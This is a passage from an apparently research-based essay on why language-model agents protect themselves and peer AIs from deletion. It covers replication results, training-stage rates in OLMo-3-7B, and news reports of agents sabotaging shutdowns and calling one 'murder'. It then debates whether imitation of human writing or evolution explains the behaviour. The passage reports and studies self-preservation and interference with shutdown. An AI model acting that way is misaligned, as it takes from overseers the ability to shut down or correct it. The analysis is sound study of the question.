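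*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication that confirmed the main effect in five models, tested whether models protect other AIs out of loyalty to them. It replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. Across four models, the human and the AI received about the same protection.

*I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026), a Duke University post about the original study, offers two explanations, and that result fits both. Models may have absorbed human loyalty from their training text, or safety training against causing harm may have led them to treat deleting a partner as harm. Loyalty would explain why they protect cooperative partners more, since deletion would harm an uncooperative partner just as much. But they also protect uncooperative partners, which an aversion to harm explains better, so both may be at work.

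The replication also followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through its later training. The combined rate of the different protective behaviours was 16.3 per cent after training on example answers, 17.5 per cent after training on people's preferences between answers, and 15.1 per cent at the end. In this model, the stages after training on example answers changed the kind of misconduct but didn't create the tendency. This is evidence against selection at those stages as its source, though larger models may differ.

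Researchers at Stuttgart and Oxford reported similar behaviour in October 2026, but news reports differ on what their headline figure measures. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), an interview with the researcher Thilo Hagendorff, 38 per cent of agents sabotaged their own shutdown. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases.

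According to ZUERST!'s *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), an article in a partisan German magazine, the agents had no task that a shutdown would endanger, and one agent called the shutdown of another "murder". It reports that the agents interfered more when more of them took part and when the shutdown was more final, and less when the researchers presented it as routine. An explicit ban reduced the interference but did not end it.

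If this account is accurate, the study is evidence that the model's reactions don't come from treating survival as a means to other goals, or at least not entirely. Imitation explains them better, because people write about murder with horror and about routine maintenance with indifference. A model that learned from their writing would react differently depending on how the researchers described the event. The researchers also regard the reactions as learned patterns of behaviour.

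Agents can also put a group's success ahead of their own. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports cases, documented by the evaluation organisation METR, in which agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to help the others. Failing at a task isn't dying, but an agent that valued survival only as a means to completing its own task would be giving up its only reason to survive. Such an agent might, however, have adopted the group's task as its own.

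### Evolution at second hand

Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour of their agents to natural selection. On their account, evolution shaped how people think about food, danger and rivals, people wrote down what they thought, and language models learned to predict the writing. The agents' behaviour would then come indirectly from the struggle for survival among the ancestors of the people who wrote the training text.

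This is partly right. If humans had never feared death, their books would contain far fewer characters who fight to stay alive, and a model trained on those books would have less to copy. So someone who thinks the urge to survive comes only from natural selection could accept the results of many of these experiments without changing their mind.

But natural selection preserves habits because they help their bearers survive or reproduce, while a model can copy a habit from text whether or not it helps the model survive. Human fears fit human dangers, such as hunger and poison. These don't threaten a model, whose use could end for reasons such as a drop in sales or the release of a better model. A tendency copied from people might therefore protect a model against the wrong things, as when an agent in a simulation steals energy that will only delay its death by a few steps.

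The training text also includes much that never helped anyone survive, such as stories of martyrs, suicide notes, and film scripts in which a computer pleads with the astronaut who is disconnecting it. A model could learn to plead from these scripts, even though no computer ever survived by pleading. It could equally learn self-sacrifice from the stories of martyrs. Which it copies depends on the role it has taken on and on its later training.

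One could test the idea by training two models that were alike except that one model's training text left out everything about creatures or machines trying to stay alive. If only the model trained on the full text resisted shutdown, imitation would be responsible. If both resisted when they had unfinished work and complied when they had finished, the better explanation would be that they resisted because they had to keep running to finish the work. Removing every trace of the subject from billions of pages would be difficult, because it appears even in recipe books, in warnings about undercooked chicken.

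Treating imitation as an indirect form of evolution also weakens the reassurance that Zador and LeCun drew from machines' lack of an evolutionary past, because a machine that learns from human writing can pick up self-preserving behavior without having had to compete to survive.
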